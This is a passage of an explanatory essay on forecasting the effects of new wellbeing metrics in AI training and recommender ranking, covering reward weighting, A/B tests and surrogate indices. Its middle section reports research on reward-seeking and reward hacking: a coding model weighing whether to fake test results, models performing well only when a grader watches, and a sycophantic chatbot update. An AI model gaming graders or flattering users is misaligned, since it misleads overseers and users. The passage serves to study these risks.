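The paper gives 71.3 for the middle model, but its component scores average 65.9. Most of the DeepSeek model's large gain came from formatting. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, PRISM got the format right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the best other method. Its accuracy was 33 per cent, compared with 31. On three tests of helpfulness and safety, PRISM scored slightly higher than the other methods on both.

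In another of the paper's tests, the researchers trained models to use tools, first rewarding only correctness and then adding rewards for format and length. Correctness stayed nearly the same under PRISM but clearly dropped under GDPO, which normalises each reward separately. Adding up the rewards kept correctness fairly stable, but the models learned format and length much less well.

PRISM makes it easy to try new weights on rewards the model has already learned, but a new wellbeing reward still needs its own branch. The preview is also only an approximation of what training at the chosen weights would have produced. In theory each branch is independent of the weights, but in practice the branches share a model and learn from answers that the combined system generates. Training each branch on its own answers instead lowered accuracy on one measure from 36.2 to 34.6 per cent, so how the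 branches work together during training matters. Each added branch also increases memory and computation, and the largest model tested had only 3 billion parameters.

Developers can also preview a metric's effects by comparing finished models from the small set that Kim and colleagues' algorithm produces. The algorithm considers a grid of possible weights but trains a new model only where the existing ones might fall too far short. It can often rule this out with arithmetic. Suppose the best achievable score is 10 with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 8 with a weight of 0.6. Each model's score changes in a straight line as the weight changes, so no model can score more than 9 at 0.7. If an existing model already scores 8.8 there, a new one could gain at most 0.2, so the algorithm doesn't train one.

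The guarantee is very conservative. With two rewards and settings that allow a shortfall of up to 20 per cent plus a fixed margin, the formula permits as many as 557 models, and with three rewards more than 200,000. The algorithm trains far fewer models than the grid has points, which makes it practical to inspect each model, for instance by having testers try to provoke bad behaviour. This inspection is necessary because the guarantee covers only the weighted score, and two models with nearly equal scores may behave very differently in ways that no reward measures.

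Developers can also forecast the rest of a training run from its beginning. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across eight models and seven training algorithms, one dominant direction of change in a model's parameters accounted for over 99 per cent of the improvement in reasoning. Change along this direction was close to linear, so early checkpoints (saved copies of the model) were enough to predict later ones. Extrapolating from them made training up to 2.5 times as fast and kept more than 96 per cent of reasoning performance. Relying on this method would be risky with a flawed wellbeing proxy, because models sometimes switch abruptly to a different way of earning reward, which a linear extrapolation would not predict.

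### Predicting which habits training will favour

A quicker test requires no training. Lu and Jiang (2026) studied why training on a combined score often improves some goals while others get worse. Under the rule they derived for small training steps, a goal improves if its reward has a positive covariance with the combined score, and so a positive effective weight, and gets worse if the covariance is negative.

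Suppose a model gives each of these four answers equally often. The objective is accuracy plus *w* times user approval, and it leaves out candour.

| Answer | Accuracy | Approval | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The covariances with the total are:

- accuracy: 0.25 − 0.125*w*
- approval: 0.125*w* − 0.125
- candour: 0.125 − 0.125*w*

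If *w* is below 1, accuracy and candour rise and approval falls. Between 1 and 2, accuracy and approval rise while candour falls, so a team that tracked only the two rewards would see only improvement. Above 2, accuracy and candour both fall. Developers can run this check by sampling answers from the current model and scoring them on every goal they care about, including those outside the objective.

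The rule describes only the next small step, and the covariances change as the model changes. Lu and Jiang also found that interference between goals was common under every algorithm they studied but depended strongly on the model. A company therefore can't assume its next model will respond as the last one did.

The same reasoning applies to a model's habits. If answers written in a certain way tend to earn more reward, training makes that way of writing more common, whether or not anyone intended it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training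 favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

A model seeks reward when it reasons about what would score highly and acts on that. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a coding model might consider faking a test result, decide that a grader would probably notice, and solve the problem properly. This model is seeking reward without hacking it, and its behaviour is fine as long as it expects a competent grader.

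Training on varied tasks limits how much practice a model gets at tricks that work on only one kind of task. Suppose a training run has 10,000 steps. If every step uses the same kind of task, such a trick can get all 10,000 steps of practice. If the steps are split evenly among 100 kinds of task, it can get at most 100. Working out what the grader rewards is useful on every kind of task, so that strategy can still get 10,000 steps of practice, as long as what the model learns on one task carries over to the others.

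The blog post *Physics of RL* uses a simplified version of this process to work out when reward-seeking wins. On each task, the model either seeks reward or relies on a skill specific to that task. Both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score, and each improves faster the more the model uses it. On a single task, reward-seeking wins if it starts out more effective and the specific skill is slow to catch up, or if it improves much faster. Adding tasks favours reward-seeking further, provided it carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do.

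The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it takes over. In the post's simulations, plotting the number of tasks needed against reward-seeking's initial rarity gives a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales. So if making reward-seeking ten times rarer triples the number of tasks needed, making it a hundred times rarer multiplies that number by about nine. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also focuses on the model's starting point and describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a habit that is already common gets more chances to earn reward and so becomes more common still.

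The post acknowledges that its assumptions are strong. It treats reward-seeking as a single trait that is either present or absent, and assumes that improving at a task's specific skill never makes reward-seeking more effective. One reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks without being a form of reward-seeking, so varied training may simply favour general competence. Another wanted the model to include how hard each skill is to learn.

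The experimental evidence is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) took copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and taught each copy that its grader favoured one thing and its users or developers favoured another. Later copies were more likely to do what the grader favoured. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to say why the results differ. Both studies compared stages of training rather than degrees of variety, so neither directly tests the prediction about varied training.

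Adding a wellbeing reward with its own prompts and grader makes training more varied. If the prediction is right, this may slightly encourage the model to work out what graders reward. A model that did this could score well on wellbeing whenever it expected a grader to check, and none of the earlier forecasts would help the developer distinguish it from a model that had learned to be kind.

### Effects that nobody thought to measure

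All these methods can predict only outcomes that someone has chosen to measure or put into a model. A sweep plots only the metrics on the team's list, and a covariance check can't predict a fall in candour unless candour has a score. OpenAI's offline tests of its GPT-4o update included no measure of sycophancy, so good results on those tests were not evidence about whether the model was sycophantic. Stray and colleagues doubt that anyone can compile a complete list of the values at stake in a recommender system.

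Reading the output can reveal effects missing from the list. In 500 responses from the Meta chatbot with the higher weight on Love reactions, there would be about 14 goodbyes instead of 4, and an attentive reader might well notice the increase without a metric. Reading won't reveal effects that build up outside the system, such as the posts publishers will write once they learn what the new ranking rewards.

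## Trials with real users and what they miss

Every forecast made before release depends on assumptions about how people will react. Companies check these assumptions by trying a change on some users before giving it to everyone.

In a *randomised launch test*, or A/B test, a computer randomly assigns each user to the new version or the old one, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the change. Suppose 500,000 people get each version of a feed. Average daily use is 40 minutes on the old version, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, and 39.8 minutes on the new one. The standard error of the difference is 40 × √(2/500,000) = 0.08 minutes. The fall of 0.2 minutes is 2.5 times the standard error, so it is probably real, and a team whose rules forbid a statistically significant fall in use would reject the new feed.

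Large platforms use trials with real users to make thousands of decisions. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and some run over 100,000. Experiments typically last between three days and three months, and most across the industry last two weeks or less.

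The test of the feed correctly measures how the change affected these people over these two weeks, but the company wants to know what will happen over several years when everyone has the new version.

### Early losses and later gains

According to participants at the workshop, a ranking change on social media takes about a month to have half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its full size exponentially, a two-week test shows about 28 per cent of the full effect and a three-month test about 88 per cent.

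An effect can also change direction. Suppose that moving clickbait down a feed cuts viewing by 1 per cent at once, because people no longer see some videos they would have clicked on. They also slowly come to trust the feed more, which eventually adds 1.5 per cent, half of it in the first 30 days. After *t* days, the total effect in per cent is:

effect = −1 + 1.5 × (1 − 2^(−*t*/30))

| Day | Effect on viewing |
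|---|---|
| 14 | −0.59% |
| 21 | −0.42% |
| 48 | 0 |
| 90 | +0.31% |
| Eventually | +0.50% |

A company that decided after two weeks would reject a change that raises viewing from the seventh week onwards.

Watch time followed a similar course after YouTube demoted the tabloid-style videos described earlier. It was down 0.5 per cent at three weeks, but the loss had reversed by three months. YouTube itself mentions only the later result, a rise of 0.5 per cent over two and a half months. Both accounts come from the same YouTube engineer, Cristos Goodrow, and neither gives a margin of error, so the direction of the change is better established than its size.

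Facebook tested a ranking formula with fewer quality terms and saw a small early gain in activity turn into a loss after two years. Cunningham and colleagues report that the largest effects came from switching off the terms against clickbait and "ad farms", but they give no figure for the loss. Facebook may also have changed everyone else's ranking during those two years, in which case the loss reflects more than the removal of the original terms.

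Sigerson and colleagues describe two more reversals. When Facebook began sending people only the most relevant notifications, they spent less time on it at first, but after a year they spent more than the control group. Microsoft deliberately gave some users of its search engine, Bing, worse results. These users made more effort to refine their searches, which could have looked like higher engagement, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

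Reversals like these seem to be rare. In 95 per cent of 200 tests at Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months. Microsoft researchers looked for an experiment in which a significant result had later become significant in the opposite direction and found none. Most participants at the workshop thought published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make better stories.

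But they also said that reversals are more common when a company changes its signals of content quality or relevance. Adding a wellbeing metric to a ranking formula is that kind of change, so the general record is less reassuring here. Some reversals may also be missing from the record, because teams usually end trials that start badly and never learn whether an early loss would have turned into a gain.

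### YouTube's changing measures of success

The result of a test also depends on the metric used to judge it. Until 2012, YouTube recommended videos largely by how many clicks they received. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* announced that watch time would become the leading signal, because people often clicked on a misleading thumbnail and then left.

After a change at YouTube, views immediately fell by 20 per cent, but the company reported that watch time rose at once and kept rising. The change would have failed a launch rule based on views and passed one based on watch time. Randomisation can make both figures reliable, but it can't show which matters more.

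Watch time was also flawed, because people sometimes stay up late watching videos they later regret. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". A model predicts ratings for viewers who don't answer, and YouTube checks its predictions against real answers that were kept out of the training data.

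Satisfaction was also an inadequate measure, because some viewers are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, YouTube also uses human ratings of how trustworthy a video is. In April 2019, Bergen and Shaw reported in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* that the company had introduced two new internal metrics in two years and was still deciding what "quality" meant.

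YouTube's history is a reasonable example of a company replacing a metric after finding a fault in it. But most of the figures come from YouTube itself, and none measures wellbeing.

### When the two groups affect each other

A launch test compares the groups correctly only if the version one person gets doesn't affect anyone in the other group, but on a social network it often does. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes a Facebook trial of a new way to reply to stories, which are short posts that disappear after a day. The old design showed a row of emojis, and the new one hid them behind a single heart or thumbs-up.

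Viewers with the new design sent about 24 per cent fewer emoji replies. The ordinary test could not detect how this affected story creators, because creators in both groups received replies from viewers in both groups. Facebook therefore also ran the trial with software that divided users into *clusters* of people who mostly interact with one another, and everyone in a cluster got the same design.

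The table compares the two methods in this trial and in two others. One concerns a Facebook service for job seekers. In the other, reported in *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, Min, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested changes to Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, that were meant to encourage sharing.

| Outcome | Randomising users | Randomising clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook: emoji replies sent | −23.6% | −23.8% |
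| Facebook: emoji replies received | +0.7% (not significant) | −6.4% |
| Facebook: share of creators who got any feedback | −0.05% | −0.91% |
| Facebook: applications to jobs that had none | +71.8% | +49.7% |
| Kuaishou: videos shared | +7.8% | +26.6% |

Even the cluster trial of story replies probably missed most of the effect on creators. Every reply sent is also received, so if all viewers had the new design, creators would receive roughly 24 per cent fewer emoji replies. The cluster trial found a fall of only 6.4 per cent, because only about 40 per cent of interactions took place within clusters. The same problem is likely at Kuaishou, where Min and colleagues divided 370 million users into about 73,000 clusters, but only 45 per cent of shares stayed within a cluster.

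At Kuaishou, people who receive a video tend to share one back, so the new features also increased sharing in the control group, and the ordinary test underestimated their effect. The jobs trial overestimated the benefit. Its new ranking favoured vacancies with no applicants, and when people in the treatment group applied for these, the control group had fewer chances to be first to apply, which lowered its figure.

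The jobs team randomised local areas, so it could also measure how employers responded. The chance that an employer would post another job rose by 17 per cent, though with a margin of error of 16 points. An ordinary test could not have measured this, because each employer would have received applications from both groups.

Cluster trials are less precise than ordinary tests, because people in the same cluster tend to behave alike and there are far fewer clusters than people. In the jobs trial, the margin of error was 3.5 times as wide as in the ordinary test, so matching the ordinary test's precision would take about 12 times as much data. Adjusting for how people behaved before the trial improves precision a lot. At Kuaishou, it removed 94 per cent of the variance in one estimate of how many users came back.

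The groups can also affect each other through the recommendation model. Suppose the new feed shows more first-aid guides, and the model learns from the resulting clicks which guides are good. If the same model ranks posts for the control group, that group's feed improves too, and the test underestimates the new feed's benefit. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) calls this *symbiosis bias*. One remedy is to train each version only on data from its own users, but this leaves each with less training data.

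### Randomising creators

Creators have little reason to adapt to a ranking that only a few viewers have, so a trial that randomises viewers can't measure how creators will respond to a full release. Companies can randomly assign creators to the two groups instead, but this is difficult because each viewer still sees one list containing posts from both groups.

Wang and Ba (2023), in *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems*, describe how to build that list. The system ranks all the posts twice, once with each formula. It then puts control creators' posts where the old formula ranked them and treated creators' posts where the new formula ranked them.

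Sometimes the old and new formulas assign different posts to the same place. For example, the old one might rank a control creator's quarrel first while the new one ranks a treated creator's first-aid guide first. Including only about 1 per cent of creators in the trial makes such conflicts rare, but only the largest platforms have enough traffic to learn much from so few creators. Resolving the conflicts at random allows larger groups, but Wang and Ba argue that this biases the result against whichever group is smaller.

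A service that promotes posts may give each creator a fixed number of views. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) points out that if a trial randomises viewers, each view delivered to the treatment group leaves one fewer for the control group.

A creator trial can measure whether people post more when the new ranking shows their work to more viewers. It is less likely to show how they learn to exploit the ranking, because that learning may take months and spread by imitation. After YouTube's change in 2012, some creators made their videos shorter so that viewers would watch a larger share of them, and others made theirs longer to collect more minutes. YouTube said neither tactic necessarily worked. At Facebook, the parties and publishers described earlier adapted over months.

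*CHASE* (2026) simulated this kind of learning. A language model played the creators, repeatedly rewriting their documents to rank higher with a second model. Over 20 rounds in six subject areas, the features that the ranking model rewarded became a poorer guide to quality as rated by a third model, even though the ranking model never changed. The pattern varied a great deal by subject. A simulation can't show how fast real creators would adapt, but it illustrates why a metric that passes a two-week test may work less well a year later.

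Companies could also compare users with people outside the service. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* describes a method from the IEEE 7010 standard, which measures both groups' wellbeing before and after a change, then subtracts the non-users' difference from the users'. If users go from 6.8 to 6.9 while non-users go from 7.0 to 7.2, the estimated effect is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. This works even when every user already has the new version, but non-users may differ from users in other ways, and both groups read the same news.

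### Who is in the average

Cunningham and colleagues note that a 1 per cent change for all users may really be a 10 per cent change for a tenth of them. A launch test that reports only averages can't distinguish the two. It also can't show which users the change harmed, because nobody experiences both versions at once.

A company can instead measure the effect on groups chosen in advance. Cunningham and colleagues cite a change at YouTube meant to reduce the "unhealthy" content viewed by the 5 per cent of users who saw the most of it. An average over all viewers would have been a poor measure of the change's success.

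Short tests also over-represent frequent users. Suppose half of a platform's users visit every day and half visit once a month. A one-week test includes all the daily users but only about 7 in 30 of the monthly ones, so 81 per cent of the people in it are daily users. If a change raises satisfaction by 1 point among daily users and lowers it by 2 among monthly ones, the true average effect is −0.5, but the test shows +0.43. The company could correct this by giving more weight to the monthly users in the test, but the test has no data on people who have already stopped visiting.

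### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

If a company can't wait two years, it can try to predict the result from early measures, known as *surrogates*. Doctors do something similar when they judge a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink, because survival takes years to observe.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one prediction:

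surrogate index = E[*Y* | *S*, *X*]

*Y* is the late outcome, *S* is the set of early measures, and *X* is what the company knew about each person beforehand. The formula gives the average late outcome among people with those early measures and that background. The company estimates it from old data, where both the early measures and the late outcome are known, and then applies it to everyone in the new trial. The predicted long-term effect is the average index in the treatment group minus the average in the control group.

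Suppose old data give this formula for how many days someone will visit in the sixth month:

index = 1 + 2.5 × (days visited in the first week) + 4 × (share of posts rated worth their time)

In a trial, the new feed lowers first-week visits from 4.0 to 3.9 days but raises the share of posts rated worthwhile from 0.5 to 0.6. The index changes by −0.25 + 0.40 = +0.15 days, so the company expects people to visit more in the long run even though they visited less in the first week.

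Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California with nine years of records. They set aside the later results for one site, Riverside, and used data from three other sites to learn how early employment predicts later employment. Employment data from the first six quarters were enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35 per cent smaller than if they had waited for the actual outcomes.

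The key assumption, *surrogacy*, is that the change affects the late outcome only through the early measures. Among people with the same early measures and background, knowing which version someone used should not help predict their late outcome. The link between the early measures and the late outcome must also be the same in the trial as in the old data. Nobody can check these assumptions from the two datasets alone, because neither contains both the version people used and the late outcome.

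A new metric can easily break the link between an early measure and the outcome it is used to predict. Athey and colleagues give the example of a shop whose past advertisements were informative, so people who clicked on them often bought something. If the shop switches to clickbait, clicks rise but purchases don't, so an index based on clicks overestimates sales. Adding a second early measure, such as time spent on the shop's website, would probably reduce the error.

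A participant at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described a similar problem with engagement after 7 days and after 60 days. The two may be correlated in past experiments because people who like a service keep using it. If a team sends everyone a notification every 7 days, it can raise 7-day engagement without making anyone like the service more. In the example above, half a day of extra visits would add 1.25 days to the index, while the true effect might be zero, or negative if people tire of the notifications.

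The same could happen with the survey term. A high share of worthwhile posts may have predicted loyalty when nobody was ranking by it. Once the feed selects posts for their predicted survey answers, it may favour ones that people feel they ought to approve of but don't enjoy. The survey results would then improve, and the old formula would wrongly predict more future visits.

Even without a new metric, old data can mislead. People with a lot of free time use a service heavily both now and later, so early use predicts later use even if it doesn't cause it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that relying on such correlations can lead to the *surrogate paradox*, in which a change raises short-term engagement but reduces the number of people who stay. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment with the number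 of advertisements on Pandora, a music service. Predictions from ordinary usage data were often biased, and some had the wrong sign.

Past experiments are a better source than ordinary usage data, but they can also mislead. If a treatment group happens to include more enthusiasts, both its early and its late results will look good. Across many experiments, these chance differences make early and late results correlate even if none of the changes had any effect. Companies can avoid this by splitting each experiment in two and comparing the early effect in one half with the late effect in the other. Few platforms have run enough long experiments to learn a good index this way, though a few such experiments are enough to show that an existing index is bad.

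Participants found it hard to beat the simple method of using the short-term effect on a metric to predict the long-term effect on that same metric. For wellbeing, this means asking the same survey question after two weeks. This avoids relying on clicks but requires the very large samples described earlier.

Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbot developers may face the same problem when they change a model or its instructions. OpenAI's trial of its sycophantic GPT-4o update gave misleadingly good results, and a surrogate learned from older, less flattering models might have been misleading too.

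### A release procedure

These blind spots suggest a way of releasing a new wellbeing metric. The company starts by writing down what it expects to happen to every goal and when, including the goals it hopes won't change. For the feed with four goals, the predictions might look like this:

| Goal | Metric | After two weeks | After six months | Stop limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Advertising revenue per user | −2% to 0% | −1% to +1% | −4% |
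| Good conversation | Replies between friends | −1% to +1% | 0% to +3% | −5% |
| Variety | Different authors per 100 posts | 0% to +5% | 0% to +5% | −10% |
| Wellbeing | Life satisfaction survey | No detectable change | 0 to +0.03 SD | Reports of self-harm content up 5% |

The dates matter because a team may expect an early fall. If YouTube had stopped demoting tabloid videos as soon as watch time fell by 0.3 per cent, it would not have seen watch time recover. Written predictions also prevent a team from explaining away a bad result or searching through dozens of metrics for a good one. If a team tests 20 unrelated metrics at the 5 per cent level and there are no real effects, on average one result will still be significant.

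A stop limit needs a measure that responds quickly. A wellbeing survey is too noisy to trigger one in the first weeks, so the table uses reports of self-harm content. These are only a partial substitute, since many harms are never reported. Repeated checks also need a stricter threshold. A team that checks a harmless change ten times at equal intervals, using the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, has about a 19 per cent chance of a false alarm. Raising the threshold to about 2.56 reduces that to 5 per cent.

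The company then releases the change in stages, for example to 0.1 per cent of users, then 1 per cent, then 10 per cent. Small stages limit how many people a mistake can hurt, but they can't rule out rare harms. If none of *n* users suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95 per cent confidence). So even if a trial with 100,000 chatbot users finds no cases, the true rate could be 3 in 100,000, or 15,000 people on a service with 500 million users. The company therefore has to keep watching for rare harms after full release.

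At least one stage should cover whole clusters or a whole country for several months, so that creators have a reason to adapt. A country with its own language is a good choice, because its publishers write mainly for local readers. The comparison with other countries will be rough, but staff can also read what publishers post and ask them why.

After the full release, the company keeps about 1 per cent of users on the old version for a year or two as a holdout. If possible, the old version should differ from everyone else's only by this one change. Companies often keep adding changes to a long trial, and Sigerson and colleagues list separating the effects of these changes as an unsolved problem. A holdout of scattered individuals won't reveal effects on publishers or public debate, so it complements the country stage but can't replace it.

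The last part is a rule for cases where testers feel that something is wrong but the metrics look good. Partnership on AI's workshop report calls qualitative research essential, because a company that doesn't know what is happening to its users can't know that it needs a new metric. Someone outside the launch team should be able to pause the release for a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, during which the team has to turn the worry into a test. For example, if testers feel that a chatbot is "slightly off", the team might ask it to criticise a set of bad plans and measure how often it praises them.

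Testers' warnings may be worth acting on even if most of them are false. Suppose 5 per cent of models that pass their tests have a serious hidden fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of the faulty models and 20 per cent of the sound ones. After a warning, the chance of a fault is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.19), or about 14 per cent. If pausing the release would reveal any fault, the pause is worthwhile whenever releasing a faulty model would do more than about seven times as much harm as the delay. The company should record how each warning turned out so that it can eventually replace these invented percentages with real ones.

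### Does it slow down improvement?

The strongest argument against long trials is that a company can test more ideas with short ones. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), a Netflix study, concludes that, under reasonable assumptions, the benefit of running more tests outweighs the greater reliability of measuring long-term effects directly.

A rough calculation favours short tests for ordinary changes. A company could run about four two-week tests in the time one two-month test takes. If 95 per cent of the short tests lead to the right decision, they produce 3.8 right decisions and 0.2 wrong ones, compared with one right decision from the long test. The short tests are better unless a wrong decision does more than 14 times as much harm as a right one does good, since (3.8 − 1)/0.2 = 14. A wrong decision about a new button colour almost certainly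 doesn't do that much harm, but one about a change that might worsen self-harm among teenagers could, and the 95 per cent figure may not apply to such a change.

Most of the procedure doesn't require waiting, because the long holdout runs after the release. If a change raises revenue by 0.5 per cent, delaying it by six months costs 0.25 per cent of a year's revenue, while withholding it from 1 per cent of users for a year costs 0.005 per cent. The larger drawbacks are that engineers have to spend time keeping an old version running and that, if the new version is better for users, the people in the holdout (ten million on a service with a billion users) miss the benefit.

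Releasing first and checking later is reasonable only if the company can undo the damage. People who followed new accounts under X's ranked feed kept following them after the ranking was switched off, and a publisher that has reorganised its newsroom around angry headlines won't change back quickly. Changes with such lasting effects need the slower stages before full release.

A platform that runs 10,000 experiments a year couldn't do all this for every one. It could reserve the full procedure for changes to quality and wellbeing signals, where reversals seem most common, and run long holdouts on a small random sample of routine changes, including some that looked slightly bad after two weeks. Sigerson and colleagues found little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time. A random sample would show how often two-week results have the wrong sign, which companies can't learn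 from trials they continued only because the early results looked good.
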